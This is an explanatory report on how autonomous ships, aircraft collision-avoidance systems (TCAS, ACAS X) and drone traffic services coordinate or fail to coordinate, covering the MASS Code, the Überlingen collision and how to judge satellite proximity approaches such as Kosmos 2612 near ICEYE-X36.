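Disagreement about whether a meeting is head-on or a crossing is often harmless, because the give-way vessel will usually turn right in either case. Disagreement about whether it is a crossing or an overtaking is more dangerous, because the two ships' duties swap depending on which rule applies.

Suppose ship S is heading north at 10 knots. Ship F is two miles away, behind S's right beam, moving at 15 knots on a course that will lead to a collision in about 15 minutes. If F's bearing, measured clockwise from S's bow, is less than 112.5°, the ships are crossing, and S must give way because F is on its right. If the bearing is greater, F is overtaking and must keep clear.

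If a half-knot current is also carrying both ships east, the two programs classify the meeting differently. S's program measures from the direction S's bow points and places F at 114°, so it classifies F as overtaking and S holds its course. F's program measures from the direction S is moving over the ground, which the current has shifted by about 3°. It gets 111° and classifies the meeting as a crossing in which S must give way, so F also holds its course.

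If the current runs west and F is actually at 111°, the errors reverse and both ships manoeuvre. S slows to let F pass ahead, while F turns about 11° to its left, aiming to pass half a mile behind S. If S slows to 7.3 knots, F's new course leads straight to S. The ships would then collide after 11 minutes instead of 15, ignoring the time they need to turn and slow down.

The half-knot current is an invented example of a real problem. Weber and colleagues point out that the COLREGs depend on a ship's heading and its speed through the water, whereas radar and radio data often give its movement over the ground. They show how a program that uses movement over the ground can mistake a head-on meeting for a crossing.

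Rule 13 addresses human uncertainty by requiring a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is. A program can apply this only if its developer has defined doubt, for example as any angle within 5° of the line. With that definition, F would give way in both examples. This would prevent the collision in the first example, but in the second, S would still slow down while F turned.

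### When the stand-on vessel has to move

Rule 17 first requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course. It may act once it is clear that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and it must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. In a crossing, if it acts before it has to, it should avoid turning left for a ship on its left, because that ship will probably turn right and the two turns would point the ships at each other.

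Rule 17 works like the handover between Starlink and passing satellites, but without a fixed time. The stand-on vessel's software has to infer from the other ship's movements whether that ship is giving way. To find the last safe moment, it also needs to know how fast the other ship can turn or stop. A court may assign part of the blame to a stand-on vessel that maneuvered before it had good reason to.

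AIM often moved too soon in the simulations because it reacted to any predicted intrusion into its safety zone, whether its ship was supposed to give way or hold its course. Weber and colleagues ran four open-sea crossings between the container ship and the tanker, with AIM steering both. When the zones were about the same size, the container ship gave way at roughly five miles. When the tanker's zone was twice as large as the container ship's, the tanker also turned, although it was the stand-on vessel.

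In another run, the container ship was on course to pass half a mile ahead of the tanker. The container ship's zone extended only 0.37 miles forward, so its software at first detected no danger, then gave inconsistent results, and finally turned the ship right. This put its predicted path inside the tanker's larger zone, so the tanker turned right too. The container ship responded by turning left, keeping the tanker just outside its own zone. Each program acted to keep its own ship's zone clear without accounting for the other's.

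The overtaking tests went worse by the standard of Rule 17, because the overtaken ship never kept its course and speed. In the first test it turned right, towards the ship passing it.

AIM also kept no record of how a meeting had begun. After each manoeuvre, it treated the new route as the ship's normal one and assessed the traffic again. An officer who starts to overtake another ship must keep clear of it even if the angle between the ships later changes, but a program without memory may reclassify the meeting halfway through. In one simulation, two ships kept recalculating and changing course in response to each other, and Weber and colleagues warn that such calculations can loop without reaching a solution.

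### One program meets its copy

Weber and colleagues published the ships' tracks but did not count collisions or near misses. *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario* (Zaccone and Martelli, 2023), a University of Genoa study, measured how close two simulated ships came to each other. Both ships ran the same route-planning program, which tries many random routes, rejects those that break its version of the COLREGs, and looks for the one that needs the least steering.

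Zaccone and Martelli ran each of six scenarios 2,000 times with random starting points and destinations. The ships crossed a square five miles wide at 10 knots, except in the overtaking scenarios, where one ship went half as fast as the other. Every minute, each ship planned a new route as if the other would keep its current course and speed. The ships did not exchange plans. A run counted as successful if they stayed at least half a mile apart.

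| Scenario | Successful runs | Closest pass in any run (miles) | Failed attempts to find a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, open water | 91.7% | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| Head-on, open water | 94.2% | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| Overtaking, open water | 95.0% | 0.04 | 9.2% |
| Crossing around a buoy | 98.8% | 0.06 | 1.2% |
| Head-on, three-mile channel | 94.8% | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| Overtaking, three-mile channel | 94.9% | 0.01 | 10.2% |

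The success rates are a poor guide to how dangerous the failures were. The open-water crossing had the lowest success rate, with about 166 failures, but in the worst of them the ships passed only about 40 metres closer than the target distance. The crossing around a buoy had the highest rate, with only about 24 failures, but in at least one of them the ships passed within about 110 metres of each other. In the channel, an overtaking ship came within about 20 metres of the other, which for cargo ships means a collision.

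Zaccone and Martelli attribute the danger of overtaking to the long time the ships spend side by side at similar speeds, and suggest a larger safety distance for overtaking. To strain the program, they had set the safety distance at half a mile, the lower end of what seafarers accept, so the failure rates don't predict how often real ships would come too close.

This was a self-play test, with no current and no sensor errors. Some of the simulated ships still came dangerously close, even though they interpreted the COLREGs the same way. The test did not show how the program would perform against one whose developer had chosen a different distance or a different boundary between crossing and overtaking.

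### Three ships and two makers

The COLREGs assign duties to pairs of ships, so a third ship can leave one of them with duties that conflict. When three ships converge on one point from evenly spaced directions, each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left. If each gives priority to holding course, all three meet at that point. If all three turn 20° to the right when they are three miles from it, they pass about 1.8 miles apart. The COLREGs don't rank the two duties, so officers have to fall back on Rule 2 and good seamanship.

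Weber and colleagues built this kind of conflict into three scenarios set in Scandinavian and Baltic waters, each with a container ship and two tankers.

| Scenario | Ship with conflicting duties | Limit on room to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Anholt | The container ship must hold course for the larger tanker and give way to the smaller one | Little room to the container ship's right |
| Fehmarn | The larger tanker must hold course for the container ship overtaking it and give way to the smaller tanker | A closed military area to the right of both ships |
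| Halland | The smaller tanker must hold course for the container ship overtaking it and give way to the larger tanker | Little room to the east of all three |

The first tests used AIM to steer every ship in all three scenarios, varying the size of the safety zones and the time at which AIM responded. The next tests, in the Halland scenario, used six mixes of ships running AIM and ships running SHIPMAN, the other maker's program. Each mix ran once with AIM's default zones, which reached 0.31 to 0.39 miles ahead, and once with zones that reached one mile ahead.

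With the default zones, ships running two makers' programs followed orderly tracks, broadly similar to those of human officers who had handled the same scenario in an earlier project. Other settings produced erratic tracks, including in some runs where every ship used AIM. Whether the ships worked well together therefore depended on their settings, even when they all ran the same program. An approval test that covers only the default settings would miss the erratic behaviour.

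The human crews' tracks were orderly throughout, although officers also interpret the COLREGs differently from one another. Weber and colleagues leave open whether the officers shared an understanding of the rules or just adapted better to what the others did. The officers in the earlier project could consult AIM but were free to reject or alter its suggestions.

The comparison was made by eye, from the tracks of a small number of runs in calm water with good visibility. AIM was also running in a mode that Wärtsilä did not yet intend for use at sea, so a finished product might do better. Still, this is a rare cross-play test of ships. Weber and colleagues found few earlier studies of what happens when self-steering ships with different safety zones meet. They also cite a 2021 review in which only 48% of studies of AI collision avoidance complied with the COLREGs at all.

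### Collisions on the water

Two accidents with uncrewed vessels are weak evidence of these failures. In July 2025, two drone boats from different makers collided during a US Navy exercise off California. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage released by Reuters, which identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. One boat, apparently Saronic's, had stopped unexpectedly, and Navy operators were trying to diagnose a software problem. The other approached it from the right at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the drifting boat's bow and appeared to continue on its course.

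The drifting boat couldn't have made a conflicting manoeuvre, so the two systems did not misread each other's planned movements. The moving boat failed to avoid a stationary object, and the reason is unclear from the account. BlackSea's boat can run by itself or under remote control, and it is also unclear from the article which mode it was in. A month earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated under tow and capsized a support boat after someone mistakenly sent a command. The July collision shows that an agent needs a safe response to a nearby craft that has broken down, as well as to one that follows different rules.

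The other accident happened in Baltimore in 2024, during a test with collision avoidance switched off. The US Coast Guard issued findings on it in 2026. Because the system was off, the accident can't show whether it would have worked, let alone how two such systems would have interacted.

### The MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for ships that can steer themselves or be controlled remotely. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary and covers cargo ships under the main international convention on safety at sea. It can apply to a single automated function, such as navigation, even if a crew on board does everything else.

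The code excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. It therefore does not cover naval drone boats like those that collided off California, though some navies have separate agreements on incidents at sea. The IMO also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to vessels under 500 gross tonnage.

The MASS Code leaves the COLREGs unchanged and gives self-steering ships no privileges over conventional ones. Under the code, an autonomous navigation system should be able to follow the COLREGs to prevent collisions. Its changes of course or speed should be "timely" and based on an assessment of the risk, and should not create another unacceptable danger. The code sets no minimum turn, response time or passing distance, so developers still have to choose the numbers that differed between AIM and SHIPMAN.

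Universal numerical limits can be impractical, because ships in a crowded strait may be unable to keep a distance that is safe in the open ocean. The code instead sets goals, and each ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) judges whether the design meets them. But two flag states could each approve a sensible system without anyone checking that the two systems work together.

The testing provisions don't close this gap. Under the code, developers should run simulations, component tests and whole-system tests, and simulation should not replace full-scale trials. The test plan should cover faults and unexpected inputs. The code calls for "interoperability" with other systems and technologies only in general terms, and it doesn't require a developer to test a ship's collision avoidance against another maker's. A flag state could ask for such a test, since it approves the test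 plan and can request further evidence.

In 2023, Weber and colleagues had argued for common standards, comparisons against human crews, and tests that mix crewed and uncrewed ships. The code does include two safeguards that could help while these are missing. A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship and should be able to take over. The ship should also keep at least 30 days of records, detailed enough to reconstruct its automated decisions. After a close pass, investigators could use both ships' records to check whether the programs had classified the encounter differently.

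Governments now have several years to try the code before it becomes binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group is due to start planning a trial period in December 2026, and work on a mandatory version is due to follow in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship-classification company DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest possible date and reports that the IMO may have to revisit the timetable. It adds that the IMO can adopt the binding code before the trial period ends, so the rules could become mandatory before governments have much experience with encounters at sea between self-steering ships from different makers.

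## How aircraft and drones coordinate their escape manoeuvres

Airliners have a mandatory shared protocol for avoiding each other, which self-steering ships lack. It is part of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, requires such a system on aircraft with more than 19 seats or weighing over 5,700 kg. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the TCAS standard gives manufacturers the decision logic as pseudocode, so they can't choose different meanings for "early" or "safe distance", as the developers of AIM and SHIPMAN did. TCAS only advises, and pilots normally fly the manoeuvre.

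### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two airliners are flying level towards each other at 450 knots each, one at 33,000 feet and the other at 33,200, about 60 metres higher. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) sets out the steps and thresholds that apply.

1. Each aircraft's TCAS sends radio queries to nearby transponders, which reply with their aircraft's identity and altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a series of replies gives the closing speed. The cycle takes one second and covers up to 30 aircraft within 14 nautical miles, according to FAA slides from 2024.
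2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. These aircraft close by a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At their altitude, TCAS warns the pilots of traffic at 48 seconds, when the aircraft are about 12 miles apart. It issues a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, or just under 9 miles, if their altitudes are also too close.
3. The lower aircraft's TCAS compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Either manoeuvre moves the aircraft about 710 feet by the closest approach. Descending would leave a gap of 910 feet, while climbing would take it through the other's altitude and leave 510, so TCAS chooses to descend.
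4. TCAS then looks for the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves at least 600 feet. "Do not climb" would leave only 200, so the pilots hear "descend, descend".
5. The lower aircraft sends a message that restricts the other to upward manoeuvres, and repeats it every second. The upper aircraft's TCAS tells its pilots to climb. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,600 feet apart.

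If two aircraft due to pass 200 feet apart both descended at the same rate, they would still pass 200 feet apart, just as two satellites that both dodge upwards may gain no separation. The aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) prevent this by exchanging a message so that one manoeuvre is chosen before the other. Usually one TCAS detects the threat slightly before the other, and the second has to choose a manoeuvre compatible with the first.

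Occasionally both aircraft choose a manoeuvre at the same moment, before either has received the other's message, and both may choose to climb. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher address then reverses its choice. Every transponder address is unique and every TCAS follows this rule, so only one aircraft reverses.

### Measured safety

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold when both had it and their pilots followed the advisories. The second figure is roughly the 64-fold reduction (8 × 8) one would expect if the two systems were independent safeguards and neither interfered with the other. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the coordination message, because a second TCAS also adds a second chance to detect the danger.

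TCAS can also cause near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without it. Even with these included, the FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

Accident records also support this but are harder to interpret. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The risk has fallen by a factor of nearly one hundred since 1970, though better air traffic control and pilot training also contributed. Private and other general aviation aircraft in the United States, most of which have no such system, collide about 160 times as often per flight hour, but their pilots also fly by eye more often near busy small airports.

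TCAS doesn't issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where an instruction to descend could be fatal. In January 2025 an American Eagle jet and a US Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended, and cite the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, a helicopter version of the newer system.

### How ACAS X computes its advisories

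Engineers found TCAS hard to improve because changing one of its many rules could have unexpected effects on others. It also gave too many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. They therefore used a model of encounters to optimise ACAS X.

In the version for airliners, the model describes each situation, or state *s*, by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are horizontally too close, and the previous advisory. For each state and each possible advisory *a*, the computer calculates

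Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max Q(*s*′, *a*′).

Here R is the immediate reward, usually a penalty. P is the probability that the next state is *s*′, and the last term is the value of the best advisory *a*′ available in that state. The computer starts with the states at the moment of closest approach and works backwards in time. The penalty is huge for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

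Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, an alert carries a penalty of 1, and an alert cuts the risk of collision by nine-tenths. If the risk without an alert is 1 in 1,000, the average penalty is 10 points for waiting and 2 for alerting, so the system should alert. If the risk is only 1 in 20,000, the average penalty is half a point for waiting and slightly more than 1 for alerting, so the system should wait.

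Waiting is sometimes best even when the danger is greater, because if the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some distance away, it may soon become clear whether it will pass above or below. In flight, the software allows for measurement errors by averaging the table's values over several possible states, weighted by their probability. It then picks the advisory with the best average.

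The model treats the other aircraft's accelerations as random, so unlike ORCA and similar methods, it doesn't rely on the other aircraft to cooperate. The aircraft coordinate only during the flight, when a message from the other aircraft adds a large penalty to every incompatible advisory. If the other aircraft can't send messages, the software uses the table alone.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as a successor to TCAS in September 2018. TCAS will stay in service for many years, so ACAS X uses the same coordination messages. An aircraft with ACAS X can therefore still coordinate escape directions with one that has TCAS.

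### The drone versions

ACAS Xu is for large drones and ACAS sXu is for small ones. Many drones climb too slowly to rely on vertical escapes, so both versions can also issue instructions to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five horizontal outputs for Xu: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Xu also has an earlier alert for keeping "well clear" of traffic, which partly replaces the judgement of a pilot looking out of the window.

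Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend, but the right pair of turns depends on the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to their own right. When one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. No simple rule covers crossing paths. ACAS Xu therefore has a second optimised table, which the leading aircraft uses to decide whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right".

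When *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) described sXu, the link that small drones would use to coordinate was still a future feature. Without that link, two drones could at first turn towards each other, and each would have to correct its course as its tracking data showed the other's turn.

ACAS X can also use radar or cameras to track aircraft that have no transponder. If several aircraft approach at once, it rates each possible advisory by its worst result against any of them, then chooses the one with the best rating. In one example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft are equally close, one on each side, so a turn either way would be equally bad and the software makes no manoeuvre.

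Some researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the large tables in less memory. Others have tried systems that learn collision avoidance by trial and error, but Katz and colleagues think this approach is often brittle.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had TCAS and had been flying at 36,000 feet. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

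| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend just as TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend", and the crew complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
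| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb", but the crew keeps descending | |

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, one advising a climb and the other a descent. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

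The controller in Zurich did not know what TCAS had advised. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians serviced the radar system, and his screen no longer displayed conflict warnings. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone. After seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, the Zurich controller turned his attention to another aircraft.

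In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. Current procedures require this, and controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported following it. The BFU also recommended that pilots never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. In the worked encounter, if the upper crew had ignored its advisory and stayed level, the lower aircraft's descent would still have opened a 910-foot gap. If the upper crew had also descended, the gap would have stayed at 200 feet.

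Engineers also updated the TCAS software. Version 7.1 detects when two aircraft in conflict are both climbing or both descending, and can reverse its advisory. This helps when one crew isn't following its advisory. The BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not depend on a radio call they might miss.

### Separating drones before take-off

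Delivery companies try to prevent conflicts between their drones before take-off. ASTM F3548, an industry standard first published in 2021, describes how competing companies can do this without handing all their plans to a central controller. Each operator uses its own traffic-management service or another company's, and describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each reserved for a set period.

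Suppose company A has reserved a block of airspace over a suburb from 12:00 to 12:04, and company B wants to cross it at 12:03. B's service checks a shared directory for other operators with plans in the area. The directory lists A's service, which sends the details of A's plan directly to B's service. B can then delay its flight, raise it or route it around the block.

To register its new plan, B's service must include codes showing that it has the latest version of every relevant plan. If A has changed its plan in the meantime, B's codes are out of date, and the directory rejects the request until B has checked again. If both companies file at once, one request goes through first and the other company has to take it into account, so they choose in turn, as aircraft do under TCAS.

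Starling's designers rejected a similar first-come rule for satellites, but drones on the ground can wait a few minutes. The rule can still be unfair, since a company that books early or reserves large blocks delays its competitors.

A drone may also leave its plan because of wind or a fault. Its service then marks the flight as "nonconforming" and notifies the other affected services. If the drone can't return to its plan, the status becomes "contingent", and the service shares where the drone may go. The other operators then have to reroute or land their own drones, or rely on onboard avoidance systems.

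Operators that take no part are a bigger problem, because the directory has no record of their flights and a route can appear free when it isn't. The European Union makes participation compulsory in designated areas, called U-space, under rules that have applied since January 2023. Drone operators there need an authorisation for each flight from a certified service provider, which checks the flight against others. Crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make their positions electronically visible in these areas.

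In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised the drone delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace around Dallas, using shared traffic-management services. The two competitors are coordinating in practice, but the authorisation is little evidence of how well the system works. Better evidence would be how often planned flights overlapped, how often drones left their plans, and how close they came to each other when they did.

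Two accidents in 2025 involved hazards that flight plans did not cover. In January, a privately flown drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. In October, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona. Neither accident was a collision between drones of different operators, so they aren't evidence of how well two traffic-management services work together.

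### Part 108 and the right of way

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case waivers. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A companion proposal, Part 146, covers companies that provide automated data services, according to Commercial UAV News.

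The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and must by law issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 3 December the rule was still under review at the White House's regulatory office, which had held it since 10 July.

The most disputed part is who gives way. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that don't broadcast it would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. There would be exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, for the airspace around busier airports and for the most densely populated areas. According to DroneXL (2026), more than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments concerned right of way, and the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask for more. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office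 later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

A pilot in a small aeroplane may not see a drone in time to yield to it. The proposal also makes each side's duty depend on a radio signal. If an aeroplane's transmitter failed without the pilot noticing, the pilot would expect the drone to yield, but the drone's software would receive no signal and might treat the aeroplane as the one that must yield.

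### Plan-and-Avoid

Plan-and-Avoid, a 2026 system by Tekaslan and colleagues, gives an aircraft gliding to a forced landing temporary priority and clears other traffic from its path, instead of relying on mutual avoidance. The software first searches for a landing path that avoids other traffic as far as possible. In more than 900 simulated engine failures, this search found a conflict-free path 60% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a simpler geometric planner.

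For the remaining conflicts, the software tells aircraft still on the ground to wait. For those in the air, it tries four kinds of instruction at once and chooses the least disruptive one that works, with a change of speed ranked as the least disruptive. An instruction also must not increase the risk between the aircraft it moves and other traffic. The table shows the instructions for all 575 conflicts and how long before each predicted conflict the software issued them.

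| Instruction | Share of conflicts | Average warning | Issued at least 35 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay take-off | 27.3% | – | – |
| Change speed | 36.2% | 380 s | 100% |
| Change altitude | 12.3% | 119 s | 84.5% |
| Take a longer route | 6.3% | 152 s | 94.4% |
| Divert to a holding point | 17.9% | 168 s | 86.4% |

The 35 seconds come from a standard for drones that detect and avoid other traffic. Of the 418 instructions to airborne aircraft, 93.5% gave at least that much warning. The shortest warning was 7.7 seconds, which would leave a pilot little time to read and act on an instruction. Planning the landing, finding the instructions and sending messages both ways took at most 5.7 seconds in total. That includes one second for the data link but no time for a pilot or controller to accept the instruction.

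Tekaslan and colleagues gave the software only one second to search for each set of instructions. With 15 seconds, it found somewhat gentler solutions and diverted fewer aircraft, but the overall mix was similar, and in an emergency finding a good solution quickly matters more than improving it slightly.

The simulated traffic was realistic, but the software had the other aircraft's future paths to within a limited position error, whereas real pilots change their plans. Tekaslan and colleagues present the system as an aid to traffic management, and would keep systems such as ACAS X as a backup for aircraft that don't follow their predicted paths.

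### When aircraft don't answer

TCAS gives an airliner's crew neither a traffic warning nor an advisory about an aircraft without a working transponder, and military aircraft sometimes switch theirs off to avoid being tracked. ACAS X might detect such an aircraft with radar or a camera, but the two aircraft could not coordinate their escape manoeuvres.

TCAS can keep working when satellite navigation is jammed, because it measures distance from the timing of transponder replies and does not rely on the aircraft's navigation equipment. Jamming the transponder frequencies, however, would block both the replies and the coordination messages.

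Drone traffic management depends more heavily on satellite navigation. A drone that doesn't know its position can't reliably stay in its reserved block of airspace. False signals could be worse, because the drone might report that it is following its plan while it is somewhere else, and other operators would get no warning.

Even when every signal works, TCAS relies on the other aircraft not deliberately defeating its advisory. The software can strengthen an instruction, but in a coordinated encounter it can reverse the instruction's direction only once if the aircraft's relative paths change. A fighter pilot who wanted to stay close could follow an airliner through each climb or descent. Before a Russian fighter collided with a US drone over the Black Sea in 2023, it had been making close passes on purpose, and coordinating which aircraft climbed and which descended would not have stopped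 those passes.

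## Telling an inspection from an attack

Collision-avoidance systems treat a close approach as an accident to prevent. In rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO), the approach is deliberate, and the operator of the approached spacecraft has to work out its purpose. The path reveals little, because almost every purpose requires the same steps.

### How one satellite approaches another

1. **Match the orbital plane.** Every orbit lies in a flat plane through the Earth's centre. Satellites in different planes cross each other's paths at high speed and can't stay together. Turning an orbit through an angle θ takes a delta-v of 2*v* sin(θ/2), which is about 130 m/s per degree at 550 km. A patient operator can do it for less. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings each orbital plane around, at a rate that depends on altitude. In a near-polar orbit, a satellite that sits 10 km above or below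 its target shifts by about one degree relative to it in 200 days. Moving there and back takes only about 11 m/s.
2. **Adjust altitude to drift closer.** Because lower orbits are quicker, a satellite flying 1 km below its target gains about 9.4 km per orbit, or roughly 140 km a day. The operator picks the height difference that gives the arrival time it wants.
3. **Hold station or circle.** On arrival, the satellite returns to the target's altitude. It can then follow at a fixed distance, with small corrections. If its orbit takes exactly as long as the target's but has a slightly different shape, it circles the target once per orbit and burns almost no fuel.

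An inspector follows these steps to photograph a satellite, and a repair craft follows them to dock with one. A spy satellite can use them to get into the beam of a target's radio link, and a jammer can overpower the signal from the same position. An attacker could also take up that position before releasing a projectile, grabbing the target or ramming it. Only an attacker planning a single high-speed collision can skip the first and last steps.

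Two approaches to the communications satellite Intelsat 901 show how hard it is to judge a spacecraft's purpose from its approach alone. In 2015 the Russian satellite Luch parked uninvited between Intelsat 901 and another Intelsat satellite, at times coming within about 10 km of them. In 2020 an American servicing vehicle approached Intelsat 901 with its owner's consent, docked with it and took over its steering. Engineers call this servicing technology *dual-purpose* because a craft that can tow a dead satellite can also tow a working one.

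### Time and fuel

A satellite approaching another at a steady 1 m/s covers one kilometre in about 17 minutes. At 10 m/s, it takes 100 seconds. These figures ignore the curvature of the orbits, which matters little over 100 seconds. It would bend the slower path noticeably, because both satellites travel more than a sixth of the way around the Earth in 17 minutes.

ICEYE-X36, the radar satellite that a Russian spacecraft approached in October 2026, orbits Earth every 95.6 minutes, according to *Spacecraft information*, a page of orbital data. At its altitude, the satellite stays in view of a ground station for at most about 12 minutes per pass. An operator with a single station near a pole would wait more than 80 minutes for the next contact. A 100-second approach at 1 m/s could begin after the satellite dropped below the horizon and end an hour before it came back. More ground stations or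 a relay through other satellites would shorten the gap, but 100 seconds still leaves a person hardly any time to look at the data and decide.

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, and the approaching satellite's remaining delta-v can matter more. A satellite 100 km behind its target in the same orbital plane can reach it one orbit later with a burn of about 6 m/s, and needs another 6 m/s to stop there. A satellite that passes 1 km away in a plane tilted by 10 degrees is gone within seconds, and would need 1,300 m/s to come back and stay. Outside observers can add up the delta-v a satellite has used but can rarely tell how much it has left.

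### The odds that an approach is an attack

Suppose that 1 uninvited approach in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are inspections. An operator sees a satellite match its orbit and close to one kilometre. Suppose this happens in 90% of attacks and 30% of inspections. All these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this approach is an attack is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.3%.

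The behaviour is three times as common in attacks as in inspections, so observing it raises the odds of an attack from about 1 to 1,000 to about 3 to 1,000. An operator who treated every such approach as an attack would still be wrong about 997 times in 1,000. To reach even odds, the operator would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in an inspection.

Further observations can supply some of that. In the table, each row adds one observation to the first, again with invented percentages.

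| Further observation | Share of attacks | Share of inspections | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.3% |
| The operator gave notice and kept to its stated plan | 5% | 50% | 0.03% |
| The satellite follows when the target moves away | 80% | 20% | 1.2% |
| The satellite's path would hit the target if its thrusters failed | 70% | 2% | 9.5% |
| The satellite releases an object towards the target | 30% | 0.1% | 47% |

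A collision path is evidence of an attack because a careful inspector avoids one. Engineers can tilt an inspector's circling path slightly so that the satellite drifts past its target if its engine fails. Following the target is weaker evidence, since an inspector that hasn't finished its inspection would also do that.

An attacker can imitate an inspector, however. If it gives notice, keeps to a safe path and leaves that path only in the last 100 seconds, everything the operator sees before then is about equally likely from an inspector or an attacker, and is almost useless for telling them apart. Even years of harmless approaches could be part of the preparation for an attack. The most decisive evidence tends to come when the operator has the least time left to respond.

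The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess. Even if a hundred uninvited approaches had taken place without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. Past approaches are also weak evidence of what would happen in a war. An operator that starts by assuming 1 approach in 20 is an attack would put the probability of an attack at 14% after the same first observation, instead of 0.3%, so two governments with identical tracking data could disagree about whether they are watching an inspection.

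### Kosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

On 16 April 2026, Russia launched a group of military satellites from Plesetsk without disclosing their capabilities. According to Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), the rocket carried a restartable upper stage suited to precise orbit changes, and released Kosmos 2610 to 2614 into one orbital plane and the other satellites into another.

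ICEYE-X36 weighs about 90 kg and takes radar images through cloud and darkness. Iceye was founded in Finland, but this satellite is registered in the United States. The company supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces. *Checkmate?*, a commentary by Juliana Suess for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure that 38% of Iceye's data contributed directly to strikes.

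Suess writes that in late May four of the Russian satellites adjusted their orbits to match the plane of ICEYE-X36. She considered a coincidence unlikely because the manoeuvre uses a lot of fuel and four satellites made it at once. But satellites launched on one rocket start in nearly the same plane, so their alignment is weaker evidence than four independent matches would be.

Accounts of that spring disagree on how close the satellites came. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* gives 13 km, while the tracking company COMSPOC estimated that Kosmos 2614 came no closer than 43 km on 29 May, according to Supercluster. Two experienced observers doubted that the Russian satellites were after ICEYE-X36. McDowell told Meduza that they would have to stay within a few hundred kilometres to track it, and that they were not doing so. Marco Langbroek,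 an astronomer who studies spy satellites, called the theory "interesting, but not proven" and pointed out that Iceye had more than 40 satellites, so being near one of them could easily be chance.

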